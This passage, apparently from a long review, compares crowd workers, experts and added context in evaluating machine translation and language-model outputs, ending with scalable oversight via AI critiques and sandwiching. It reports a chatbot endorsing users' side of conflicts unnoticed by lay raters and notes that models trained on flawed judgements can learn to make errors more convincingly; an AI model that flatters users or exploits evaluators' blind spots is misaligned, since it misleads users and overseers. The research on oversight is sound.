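| "will open" instead of "will not open" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "Ministry" without "The" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Comma after "Tuesday" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

If a second translator ignores the comma (6.0) and a third marks only the mistranslation (5.0), the segment's score is the average of the three scores, 5.7. A reader who knew no Chinese could find the missing article and the comma and would give a penalty of 1.1. That reader could not tell from the English alone that the meaning was reversed, the error that accounts for most of the true penalty.

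The weight of 5 for a major error is partly a statistical choice. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose the one that best combined a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. They also dropped the "critical" severity level that many versions of MQM include, because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. That was sensible for news, but it would be a serious gap for medical instructions, where a dangerous dose would carry the same five-point penalty as a wrong place name.

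### Crowd workers and professionals on one scale

Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), once from crowd workers and once from professional translators. Different professionals did the error marking. This design separates the effect of the rater from that of the format, which the older translation data had mixed together. These are some of the averages for English to German:

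| Version | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Second-best machine translation | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Across all ten versions, average crowd ratings ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 and average professional ratings from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The best human translation scored 0.20 points higher than the best machine translation with the crowd and 1.21 points higher with the professionals.

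The crowd's ranking for this language pair was better than its narrow range suggests. It put 41 of the 45 pairs of versions in the same order as the MQM scores. Its clearest mistake was to place the human paraphrase below two machine translations, when the professionals placed it above all the machine translations. Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

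For Chinese to English, the crowd's ranking was much worse. It matched the MQM order on only 27 of 45 pairs, when random ordering would match about 22, and it put a machine translation first. This may be because the crowd judged mainly by how the English read. In the error marks, machine translations had about 1.5 times the accuracy penalty of human ones but only 1.1 times the fluency penalty, so fluency alone would have given raters little basis for telling them apart.

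Professionals gave three ratings per segment and crowd workers gave one, which confounds the comparison. Extra ratings reduce noise, but they don't push averages further apart. The noise is also small. If single ratings vary by about one point and their errors are independent, the average of 1,418 of them varies by about 0.03. The confound therefore can't explain the narrow range of the crowd's averages. It may explain some of the disorder in the Chinese–English ranking, where eight of the ten crowd averages lay between 4.99 and 5.11. Each professional also rated all ten versions of the same documents, so differences in how severely they rated cancelled out.

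The rating format mattered less than who did the rating. The professionals' simple 0–6 scores produced almost the same ranking of the versions as MQM, with one pair reversed for German and one tied for English, but the two methods agreed only moderately on single segments (Kendall's tau of about 0.5). An organisation that only wants to rank systems could apparently save money by asking professionals for a score instead of a full list of errors.

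The paper's main claim, that crowd evaluation correlates poorly with MQM, is based on the shared task's official ratings, which are weaker evidence about expertise than the 0–6 ratings. Researchers and translators, not crowd workers, produced the official English–German ratings, and they rated only about one segment in two. For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. In the 0–6 ratings, crowd workers did worse than experts by a large margin for one language pair and, at least in ranking, by a fairly small one for the other.

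### Knowledge or attention?

Crowd workers know less than experts, and they also have good reason to hurry because they earn little per task. A crowd may therefore miss an error that any careful reader would see.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that many Mechanical Turk workers rushed their ratings. The workers rated stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. The study used 200 prompts, each with a story by a person and stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose writing often makes little sense. Although the researchers had screened workers by country and track record, about 42% of ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Amazon's records showed an average time of six minutes for one worker, but that worker's true median was 13 seconds,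 about a quarter of the fastest English teacher's time.

When workers saw only one kind of story, they gave human and GPT-2 stories similar average scores, while English teachers could tell the two apart. Workers also scored the human stories higher when they saw one of each side by side. Comparison therefore helped with faults that the workers could see but had not weighed properly. It can't be expected to help in the same way with faults that workers lack the knowledge to recognize, such as a drug interaction they have never heard of.

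The teachers had trouble too, taking longer over GPT-2's stories than over human-written ones and agreeing less about them. Karpinska and colleagues still recommend experts whenever possible, but their results don't show how much of the teachers' advantage came from literary knowledge and how much from reading the stories properly.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 untrained Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a model. Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, when guessing would give 50%. Yet with both models, about half of their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine. In a sample of their explanations, 47% of the labelled reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Short training with examples raised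 accuracy to 55% at most.

This evidence for experts is limited because Clark and colleagues tested none, and because failing to guess who wrote a text is different from failing to judge its quality. A perfect machine-written recipe, for example, should be impossible to identify. The finding about reasons matters more, because language models improved in form first. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites similar evidence about summaries. Crowd workers could judge some qualities with care, but usefulness and repetition were very hard for them to judge and called for experts.

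### Empathy and emotional support

More recent studies have examined qualities that most people think they can judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected judgements of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts in communication and a varying number of crowd workers answered questions such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The 21 questions came from four published or newly designed frameworks.

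The experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58, while crowd workers agreed with the median expert judgement at 0.33. Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different, which the experts marked as dismissing the person's emotions. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others saw the reply as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more or showing understanding. At least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, whereas no expert contradicted another in this way.

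Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers gave supporters credit for good intentions. Workers with an hour of training on one framework still fell short of the experts, and averaging the workers' ratings didn't remove the gap either.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people notice when a chatbot takes the user's side. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and gave it the role of a friend, a therapist or no role. They then classified what the replies did. Soothing comforts the user, and reframing offers another way to see the situation. Endorsing agrees with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame, which might make a conflict worse.

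For the lay test, 94 American adults judged 90 replies, with about three people judging each reply. They received plain-language versions of the definitions and marked which behaviours were present. Two raters with clinical training independently marked 60 of the same replies. The researchers then checked the lay majority against the cases on which both trained raters agreed:

| Behaviour | Agreement between the trained raters (kappa) | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority left it unmarked when absent |
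|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

Lay people missed 12 of 30 confirmed cases of endorsing, even though the researchers had told them what to look for. The friend role made the model endorse more and the therapist role made it endorse less, but lay people rated the two almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have missed the difference.

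The 60% estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also often disagreed about endorsing. When Chi and colleagues averaged the ratings in each group, the lay and trained averages had a kappa of 0.41 for endorsing, about the same as the two trained raters had with each other. Averaging reduces noise, so this agreement doesn't show that lay people are as good as the trained raters, but it makes the gap look smaller than the missed cases suggest. The study also didn't measure harm, and agreeing with a user who really has suffered an injustice may be the right response.

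### When clearer instructions help more

When people disagree because the question is vague, better instructions help more than expertise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all doctoral students, each coded 100 texts per task without discussing them. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each coded 20 texts from one task using the same instructions.

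Agreement between crowd workers and researchers was consistently lower than agreement among the researchers. But the researchers' agreement ranged from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. Crowd workers also disagreed most about the texts that divided the researchers, so the texts or the instructions caused much of the difficulty.

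For one task, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then coded the same texts again. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of this gain may have come from working on the new rules together, which would have given them a shared understanding beyond the written rules. Still, the gain was large enough that anyone whose evaluators disagree should check the instructions before paying for more qualified people. The researchers were trained in political science but weren't specialists in all 14 topics, so the study is better evidence about careful, educated coders than about deep experts.

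All of these studies measure lay people by their agreement with better-trained people, so lay people can almost never score higher than the experts, even where they are right. Kumar and colleagues had one independent check, because some of the people who had asked for support had rated the replies themselves. The crowd agreed with these support-seekers more closely than the experts did on six of the nine questions in that framework, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers warn that support-seekers and crowd workers may both simply have been generous. But a support-seeker's answer surely counts for more than an expert's on whether a reply made them feel understood.

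### Can a crowd replace an expert?

Defenders of crowd evaluation reply that several workers together may be a good substitute for an expert, even if one careless worker is not. Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, made this case with 200 screens from a 2008 evaluation of German–English news translation. Experts had already ranked the five machine translations on each screen. Five Mechanical Turk workers then ranked each set, for a total cost of $9.75.

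A single worker agreed with the experts on 41% of pairs, compared with 33% expected by chance, since ties were allowed. Five workers with equal votes agreed with them on 53%. When Callison-Burch gave more weight to workers who had agreed more with others, five workers reached 58%, the same rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Weighting helped because the quality of the work varied widely. The worker who completed the most tasks did barely better than chance, probably because they were clicking at random.

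The task was unusually favourable to non-experts. Workers saw a professional's translation of each sentence, so they could look for differences in meaning without knowing German. Machine translations in 2008 also had many errors that any English speaker could see. The "experts" were computational linguists who built translation systems, not professional translators, so the workers had a lower standard to meet. Callison-Burch also cites earlier work in which groups of non-experts matched a single expert, but on tasks such as judging how similar two words are, for which fluent speakers already have the necessary knowledge.

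Later researchers argued that crowd judgements alone could measure translation systems reliably if careless workers were filtered out. The organisers of the annual translation evaluation mixed crowd and expert judgements in 2012 and 2013, but returned to experts in 2014 because agreement was too low for some languages. By 2020 they were using crowd workers again for translations into English, and those were the ratings that matched MQM poorly for Chinese.

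Pooling judgements works well when the mistakes are mostly random, like those of people in a hurry. It doesn't help when most people share a blind spot, and filtering out unreliable workers can make the results worse. Suppose a crowd includes one pharmacist, who keeps choosing paracetamol while the others choose ibuprofen. A system that gives less weight to people who disagree with the majority will treat the pharmacist as a careless worker. It is safer to test workers on items that experts have already judged, so checking a crowd still takes some expert work.

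### Cost and priorities

Experts cost more than crowd workers, and there are fewer of them. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) paid dietitians and clinical psychologists $75 each for 25 comparisons with short explanations, or $3 per comparison. Callison-Burch had paid crowd workers about one cent to rank five translations. The tasks and years differ, but the price of one expert judgement can buy many from a crowd.

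The total cost can still be modest when the purpose is to rank systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely reproducing their full ranking, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.9, would take 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. The MQM guidelines put the cost at roughly a dollar per segment with three translators, so at that price even the Chinese to English ratings would cost less than $4,000 per system. Fewer ratings were needed when they were spread over many documents, with only three consecutive sentences from each. Costs rise much faster for long professional documents, such as those in GDPval, where one comparison took more than an hour.

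Experts also disagree about what matters. Of the six translators who marked errors in the English–German texts, the strictest gave 23% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 15% fewer. One often marked phrasing as awkward, while another barely used that category. Two of the mathematics teachers in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* wrote almost opposite criteria for explaining quadratic equations. One wanted the answer to leave out what the discriminant (the part of the formula under the square root) does, and the other wanted its implications included. An evaluation with only one of these teachers would present a personal teaching style as the standard of the profession.

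Some expert priorities may be wrong for the people who will use the output. A lawyer may prefer a thorough contract summary that a tenant can't follow, and a translator may prefer a free translation when the reader wants a literal one. Experts have no special authority on whether a layperson finds an explanation clear. An evaluator who wants to know whether medical advice is safe and whether patients understand it should ask pharmacists about safety and patients about clarity. Averaging the two groups' overall preferences would let a friendly tone offset a recommendation for a dangerous drug.

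## The case for giving non-experts more context

A pharmacist who sees only the last message of the warfarin conversation will probably accept both answers, because either painkiller is ordinary advice for a headache. A lay person who sees the whole conversation, along with a note that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin, can easily pick the safe answer. People who want to give evaluators more context argue that missing context also causes many mistakes that look like a lack of knowledge.

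The inequality behind the case for experts doesn't count against this argument. An evaluator's response can't reveal more about an error than the evaluator's impression does, but that impression depends on the screen as well as on the evaluator. Let E be whether the advice is dangerous, X the answer and C the earlier conversation. Then

I(E; X, C) = I(E; X) + I(E; C | X)

The last term is what the conversation adds for someone who has already read the answer, and it is never negative. If few people who ask about headaches take warfarin, any reader learns almost nothing about the danger from the word "ibuprofen" alone.

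The conversation on the lay person's screen supplies a fact about the case that every evaluator needs and nobody can know without seeing the conversation. The note supplies a fact about the subject, which the pharmacist already knows. Only facts about the subject could let a non-expert replace an expert. The experiments on context mostly vary the facts about the case, so they are better evidence that evaluators see too little than that more context can replace training.

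The two kinds of fact can be hard to separate because experts fill gaps from memory. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether simplified legal sentences kept their original meaning. Two of them gave the lowest score more often than the other three, and the researchers suggest that these two may have used their expertise to infer context and case law that weren't on the screen. If so, some of their apparent strictness came from background that the researchers could have shown to all five.

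Context can help an evaluator in at least six ways:

| The evaluator can | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Read the surrounding text | The earlier messages about warfarin | Advice that ignores something the user has said |
| Check a source or a reference answer | The original of a translation, or a professional's version | A reversed or missing meaning |
| Know who is asking and why | The asker's age, illness or purpose | A good general answer that is wrong for this person |
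| Follow citations to evidence | A page on drug interactions | A claim that the cited page doesn't support |
| See the result of running code | The web page that a program produces | A program that looks right but doesn't work |
| Apply instructions and graded examples | A definition of "dangerous" with three marked answers | An error the evaluator would have thought trivial |

### Reading the surrounding text

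The clearest experiment used professional translators, who had all the knowledge the task required. Hassan and colleagues had reported in 2018 that a machine translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their evaluators were bilingual crowd workers who scored sentences one at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professionals to choose between the same human and machine translations, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article of about eight sentences.

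Four translators saw the Chinese original and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and chose the version that read better. They could also call a tie, and the table leaves ties out:

| Question | Text on screen | Chose the human translation | Chose the machine translation | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
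| Meaning | Whole article | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English | Whole article | 99 | 44 | 69% |

The professionals showed no significant preference on meaning when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human translations when they judged whole articles. In one article about an app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A translator who sees only one of those sentences may accept the name, but anyone who reads the whole article will notice that it changes.

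Another possible explanation is that a verdict on eight sentences pools eight small differences, which strengthens whatever preference people already have, even if context doesn't matter. This may well explain the results for English, where the translators already preferred the human versions sentence by sentence. On meaning, however, the sentence verdicts slightly favoured the machine, so pooling alone would have helped the machine.

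The machine in this study translated each sentence separately, so inconsistent names were a typical fault. Current language models can process a whole article, so the size of the effect is out of date. The study still shows that experienced professionals can miss a difference in quality because the screen shows them too little context. It doesn't show that a crowd would benefit as much from more context, and Läubli and colleagues left that question to later work.

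*Why They Link* (2026) provides some evidence from an easier task, in which crowd workers labelled people's reasons for putting links in social media posts. The workers matched experts well, with a kappa of 0.79. They found the purpose unclear in 27% of posts overall but in 49% of short replies, which make little sense without the conversation around them. When workers saw the surrounding thread for some unclear posts, four of five chose the same reason for one post, and they split three to two on another. Two posts prove very little, but the high share of unclear replies suggests that the missing thread was a large part of the problem.

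### Checking a source or a reference

Läubli and colleagues also varied whether translators saw the Chinese original. Contrary to their expectations, translators who saw it preferred the human versions less strongly than those who didn't. This is poor evidence against showing sources, because the two groups also answered different questions. Most of the translators who saw the original were native Chinese speakers, and Läubli and colleagues suspect that they were more tolerant of the machine's literal English.

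An evaluator who can't read Chinese can't use the original text, but might be able to use a professional's translation as a reference. Callison-Burch's crowd workers had such a reference, and as a group they did well. The crowd workers who later compared Chinese–English translations with a reference did badly, so having one doesn't guarantee good judgement. Evaluators may also mark a correct translation down because its wording differs from the reference. To avoid this bias, Hassan and colleagues had their evaluators compare translations with the source instead. Similarly, a lay evaluator might treat a reference answer to a medical question as the only correct one.

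### Knowing who is asking

For many questions, an evaluator can't judge which answer is best without knowing who asked. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, may be different if the asker has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 questions from five datasets used to test language models. GPT-4o classified 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information.

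The researchers had AI models write up to ten follow-up questions for each unclear query, with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". In a check on a sample of queries, people considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important. Paid evaluators then compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, nobody saw the extra context. In the second, the models answered without it but the evaluators saw it. In the third, both the models and the evaluators had it. Three people judged each of 100 queries for every pair and condition, which gave 2,700 ratings. The table shows the average share of evaluators who gave the majority verdict:

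| Models compared | No context | Evaluators have context | Models and evaluators have context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% | 74% | 74% |

Three people who chose at random, and called a tie one time in ten, would score about 69%, so the evaluators without context agreed hardly more than they would have by guessing. Agreement rose in every row with context, but only the nine-point rise for Claude and Llama in the last column was statistically significant.

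The second condition is the fairest test of the screen, because the evaluators judged the same kind of answers as in the first, written without context. None of its gains was significant, and the evaluators still preferred the same model in all three pairs. Their preference between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed only in the third condition, where the models had written new answers, probably because GPT-4o was better at using the context. AI judges reacted much more strongly, changing their preferred model in all three pairs in the second condition, although for Claude and Llama they had started from a virtual tie.

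Evaluators given context also gave different reasons for their choices. The share based on surface qualities such as style, tone and length was about five to seven points lower, as supporters of context would hope. But before choosing, these evaluators also had to mark whether each answer met each of the asker's requirements. A checklist makes people attend to content, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the context.

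The choice of asker matters too. When an AI judge rated how well GPT-4o's standard answers suited different people, it gave higher ratings for Western users, people on high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Its ratings correlated moderately with human ratings for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28). An evaluation whose invented askers are all healthy young professionals will reward models for serving that group.

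### Following citations and running code

A citation lets a lay evaluator check a claim without knowing the subject, but only if the evaluator opens the page and works out whether it supports the claim. An evaluator who only notices that an answer has links may prefer six irrelevant links to one good one. Showing the cited passage beside the claim saves work, but whoever selects the passage then decides what the evaluator will read. A simple test would show the passages to half of the evaluators and only the links to the other half.

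Most people can't read code, but they can run a program and see that a button does nothing. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site where users compare two programs and can run, click through and edit them. The site shows the results only after both programs have finished, so that a faster model doesn't win votes for its speed. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. Both programs looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working, attractive page.

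To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 sessions and judged it themselves. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). But no group judged the programs without running them, so the study can't show how much running them helped. The voters also included 15 volunteers with programming experience, and many of the others may have been programmers too.

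Zhuo and colleagues made this comparison with AI judges. Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with the human votes more often when they received the results of running the code, such as error messages and screenshots. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 55% to 64%, while InternVL3-78B's fell from 57% to 47%. Part of the overall gain comes from the study's design, because the people who cast the votes had seen the programs run.

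Seeing a program run is also different from testing it. In 72% of the sessions in which the site recorded clicks and typing, the user interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to find a broken button, but not to discover that a shop's website stores passwords in plain text. Running code exposes the errors that appear in ordinary use, but finding the others requires knowing what to test.

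### Explanations, instructions and graded examples

The closest test of whether supplied facts can replace a judge's own knowledge of the subject also used AI judges. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify requests as safe or unsafe. One set contained 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Short explanations of the new terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and some weaker models caught up with stronger ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed unsafe requests against false alarms.

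On a second set, with regional terms in four other languages, explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the models already knew the terms. This fits the idea that explanations help by filling gaps in knowledge. It would be encouraging to see the same pattern in people, for example if a note on drug interactions helped lay evaluators a lot but pharmacists not at all.

Instructions can help a great deal, as they did when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote vague definitions. But written criteria can leave out what their writers take for granted. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers wrote criteria after working with members of the communities concerned. A co-author who had missed those conversations then applied the criteria and took one of them to forbid any embellishment, which its writers hadn't intended.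 If a member of the research team can misread a criterion, so can a crowd worker. A marked example of acceptable embellishment would probably have prevented this mistake, but not all others.

James reports that novices become more consistent with structured feedback, well-chosen examples and repeated exposure. Repetition alone seems to have little effect on consistency. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence at the start and end of a long annotation project. They became faster, but agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) stayed at about 0.29 among non-experts and rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 among experts.

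### When more context lowers agreement

Greater agreement among evaluators can be a misleading measure of whether added context helps, as a study of job applications shows. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, sometimes from the letter alone and sometimes from the letter and the CV. Because all the evaluators were AI models, the study's figures don't describe how human recruiters behave.

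With only the letters, the evaluators largely agreed on which model had written the best letter for a candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. Adding the CV cut this to 0.27, but their agreement on which candidates were best rose from 0.88 to 0.91. A researcher who looked only at the agreement about models would conclude that the CV had confused the evaluators.

The two results fit together because the CV gave the evaluators something better to judge. When they had only letters, they rewarded qualities such as similarity to the wording of the job advert. With the CV available, the gap between the most favoured writer and the average shrank from 0.45 points to 0.12, and what remained was mostly small and noisy. The evaluators had stopped agreeing about something that shouldn't have mattered much in the first place. (One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, became more biased towards particular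 writers, so the improvement wasn't universal.)

The CV also made the evaluators stricter. A well-written letter can make almost anyone look suitable when there is nothing to check it against. With the CV added, the average score fell from 6.05 to 4.83 for candidates who fitted the job well and from 4.16 to 2.71 for the weaker group.

### How much context is enough?

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, found that people were similarly generous. Crowd workers judged replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Different workers saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Those who saw none rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. This is worrying for safety evaluations, because evaluators who can't see a problem will tend to pass the answer.

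The effect of showing earlier conversation on agreement depended on the question. When workers judged whether a recommendation fitted the user's request, kappa rose from 0.53 with no earlier conversation to 0.61 with part of it and 0.70 with all of it. When they judged whether the reply was useful, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68 and then fell to 0.56. Workers who judged usefulness could also see the user's next message, which often showed directly whether the user liked the suggestion, so they needed the earlier conversation less. The fall may also be due to chance, since there were only 40 conversations.

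Siro and colleagues found that showing raters only the user's first request produced ratings about as consistent as showing them the whole conversation, with much less effort. This worked because people seeking film recommendations usually said early on what kind of film they wanted and kept to it. In a medical conversation, the first message might be about sleep and the fourth about warfarin, so showing only the first could hide the fact that matters most.

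Evaluators also take longer when they see more context. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared two years of a large translation evaluation. In 2019, evaluators saw one segment at a time, in order, and couldn't go back. In 2020, they saw the whole document on one screen. The average time to evaluate 200 segments rose by 68%, from 66 to 111 minutes. It rose by 37% for documents with fewer than ten segments and by 74% for those with more than 20.

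The benefit of the extra time is less clear. If scores within 15 points of each other count as agreement, kappa for whole documents rose from 0.28 to 0.33, but kappa for the average of the segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. The texts and translation systems also differed between the two years, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the screen.

The right amount of context clearly depends on the task, so the best way to find it is a small trial. One way to run it is as follows:

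1. Choose a sample of outputs that includes the kinds of error that matter, and have experts judge it with every available piece of context. Experts who see a sparse screen would pass its blind spots on to the standard.
2. Have non-experts judge the same sample with the barest usable screen.
3. Add one item of context and give the new screen to a fresh group. Repeat for each further item.
4. At each step, record agreement with the experts, the time per judgement and the share of verdicts that changed.
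5. Give one more group an unchanged screen and another group irrelevant context of similar length, to find out how many verdicts change for no good reason.

The last step is based on work by Alloula and colleagues, who measured how often an AI judge changed its verdict when it was given more context, and used shuffled explanations as a control. Irrelevant explanations barely affected the AI judges' accuracy, but they may distract tired human evaluators more.

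Suppose non-experts judge 200 pairs of medical answers, and pharmacists have already picked the safer answer in each pair. The figures below are invented, and each verdict is the majority choice of five people:

| Screen | Agreement with pharmacists | Verdicts changed by the new item | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last message only | 54% | – | 1.0 min |
| Plus the whole conversation | 60% | 18% | 1.8 min |
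| Plus notes on drug interactions | 82% | 28% | 2.5 min |
| Plus graded examples | 84% | 10% | 2.8 min |
| Plus full patient leaflets | 83% | 13% | 6.5 min |

When there are only two possible verdicts, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one. If F is the share of verdicts that changed and Δ is the gain in agreement with the experts, then

share corrected = (F + Δ) / 2

share spoiled = (F − Δ) / 2

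The notes on drug interactions changed 25% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong. The leaflets changed 6% from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, and more than doubled the time taken. Agreement barely changed with the leaflets, even though they altered about one verdict in eight, because the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out.

The graded examples are harder to assess. The standard error of a gain is roughly √(F/n), where n is the number of pairs. Here the error is about 2 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be luck. If the group with an unchanged screen also reversed about 10% of the verdicts, there would be no evidence that the examples had any effect. The researcher could test the examples on more pairs or leave them out.

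Adding items in a fixed order can hide how they work together. The notes on drug interactions would have looked worthless without the conversation, because they only help someone who knows that the user takes warfarin. Once the screen seems good enough, removing each item in turn shows what is lost without it. It also helps to compare the final figure with how often the pharmacists agree with each other. If they agree on 90% of pairs, non-experts at 82% are still missing something, and the next step is to look at the pairs they got wrong.

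### What more context can't fix

An evaluator given 40 pages of leaflets may read none of them properly. The long screen then costs more than the short one, and researchers will trust the result too much because they assume the evaluator saw the warning on page 31. Putting the relevant line beside the answer solves this, but whoever builds the screen has to know which line is relevant, and a lay person may never think of drug interactions. If the warning appears only when one of the answers is dangerous, evaluators can also infer the verdict from its presence alone.

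Selecting context takes expert work, but less than judging every answer would. If 50 models each answer the same 200 questions, there are 10,000 answers to judge but only 200 sets of notes for experts to write. The saving disappears when every output needs its own notes, as a legal memo on an unusual contract does.

Context can also push evaluators towards a verdict. The follow-up questions in the study by Malaviya and colleagues directed attention to the asker's listed requirements, so an answer that met them all could be rated highly despite being wrong about something else. AI-written critiques are riskier because they argue for a conclusion. Evaluators may also stick to judgements they have already made. On the 2020 translation screen, they could revise earlier scores after reading further, but Grundkiewicz and colleagues found that only 1.9% of scores were changed. The evaluators may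 have read ahead and had little to correct, or they may not have bothered to go back. Either way, it is safer to show the context before asking for any score, and to use fresh evaluators when testing a new screen.

Some judgements depend on knowledge that won't fit in a note of reasonable length. James observes that legal text often needs experts, who can apply specialised concepts consistently and resolve ambiguities that others would misread. A lay evaluator can learn from a note that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. But if the user mentions a herbal supplement that isn't in the notes, the evaluator will probably take the omission as a sign that it is safe, while a pharmacist may know enough about how warfarin works to be suspicious.

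## Whether AI assistance can stand in for expertise

A lay evaluator without notes on drug interactions could ask a language model for help. The model might critique an answer, for example by pointing out the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Or two copies of a model might debate, each arguing for a different answer, with the evaluator as judge. Unlike a pharmacist's notes, these texts may be wrong, and they push the evaluator towards a verdict.

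Developers want AI assistance for evaluators because models increasingly produce work that the available evaluators can't check unaided. If evaluators reward errors they can't see, training on their judgements can teach a model to make those errors more convincingly. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They hope that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with it. For example, someone who has never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin can look it up in a minute once a criticism has named the two drugs.

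### How a sandwiching trial works

To test whether AI assistance works, researchers need questions whose answers they can check but that evaluators can't answer reliably. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a model that does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. In Cotra's version, the non-experts could also retrain the model. Most experiments use a simpler design in which people answer questions with the model's help and researchers compare their answers with known ones instead of asking experts.

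A trial with the two headache answers could go like this:

1. Pharmacists record that the paracetamol answer is safer. The evaluator doesn't see their verdict.
2. A lay evaluator reads the conversation and both answers, and picks the ibuprofen answer with 60% confidence.
3. The evaluator reads a critique or a debate, or questions a chatbot.
4. The evaluator chooses again, this time picking the paracetamol answer with 85% confidence.
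5. The researcher asks the model directly which answer is safer.
6. The researcher checks the evaluator's two verdicts and the model's verdict against the pharmacists'.

Over many trials, assisted evaluators should do better than both the model and their own unaided performance. If they only improve on their unaided performance, they may just have copied a model that knew more than they did, in which case an LLM judge could have done the job more cheaply.

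### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. Each question had three summaries: one by a model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

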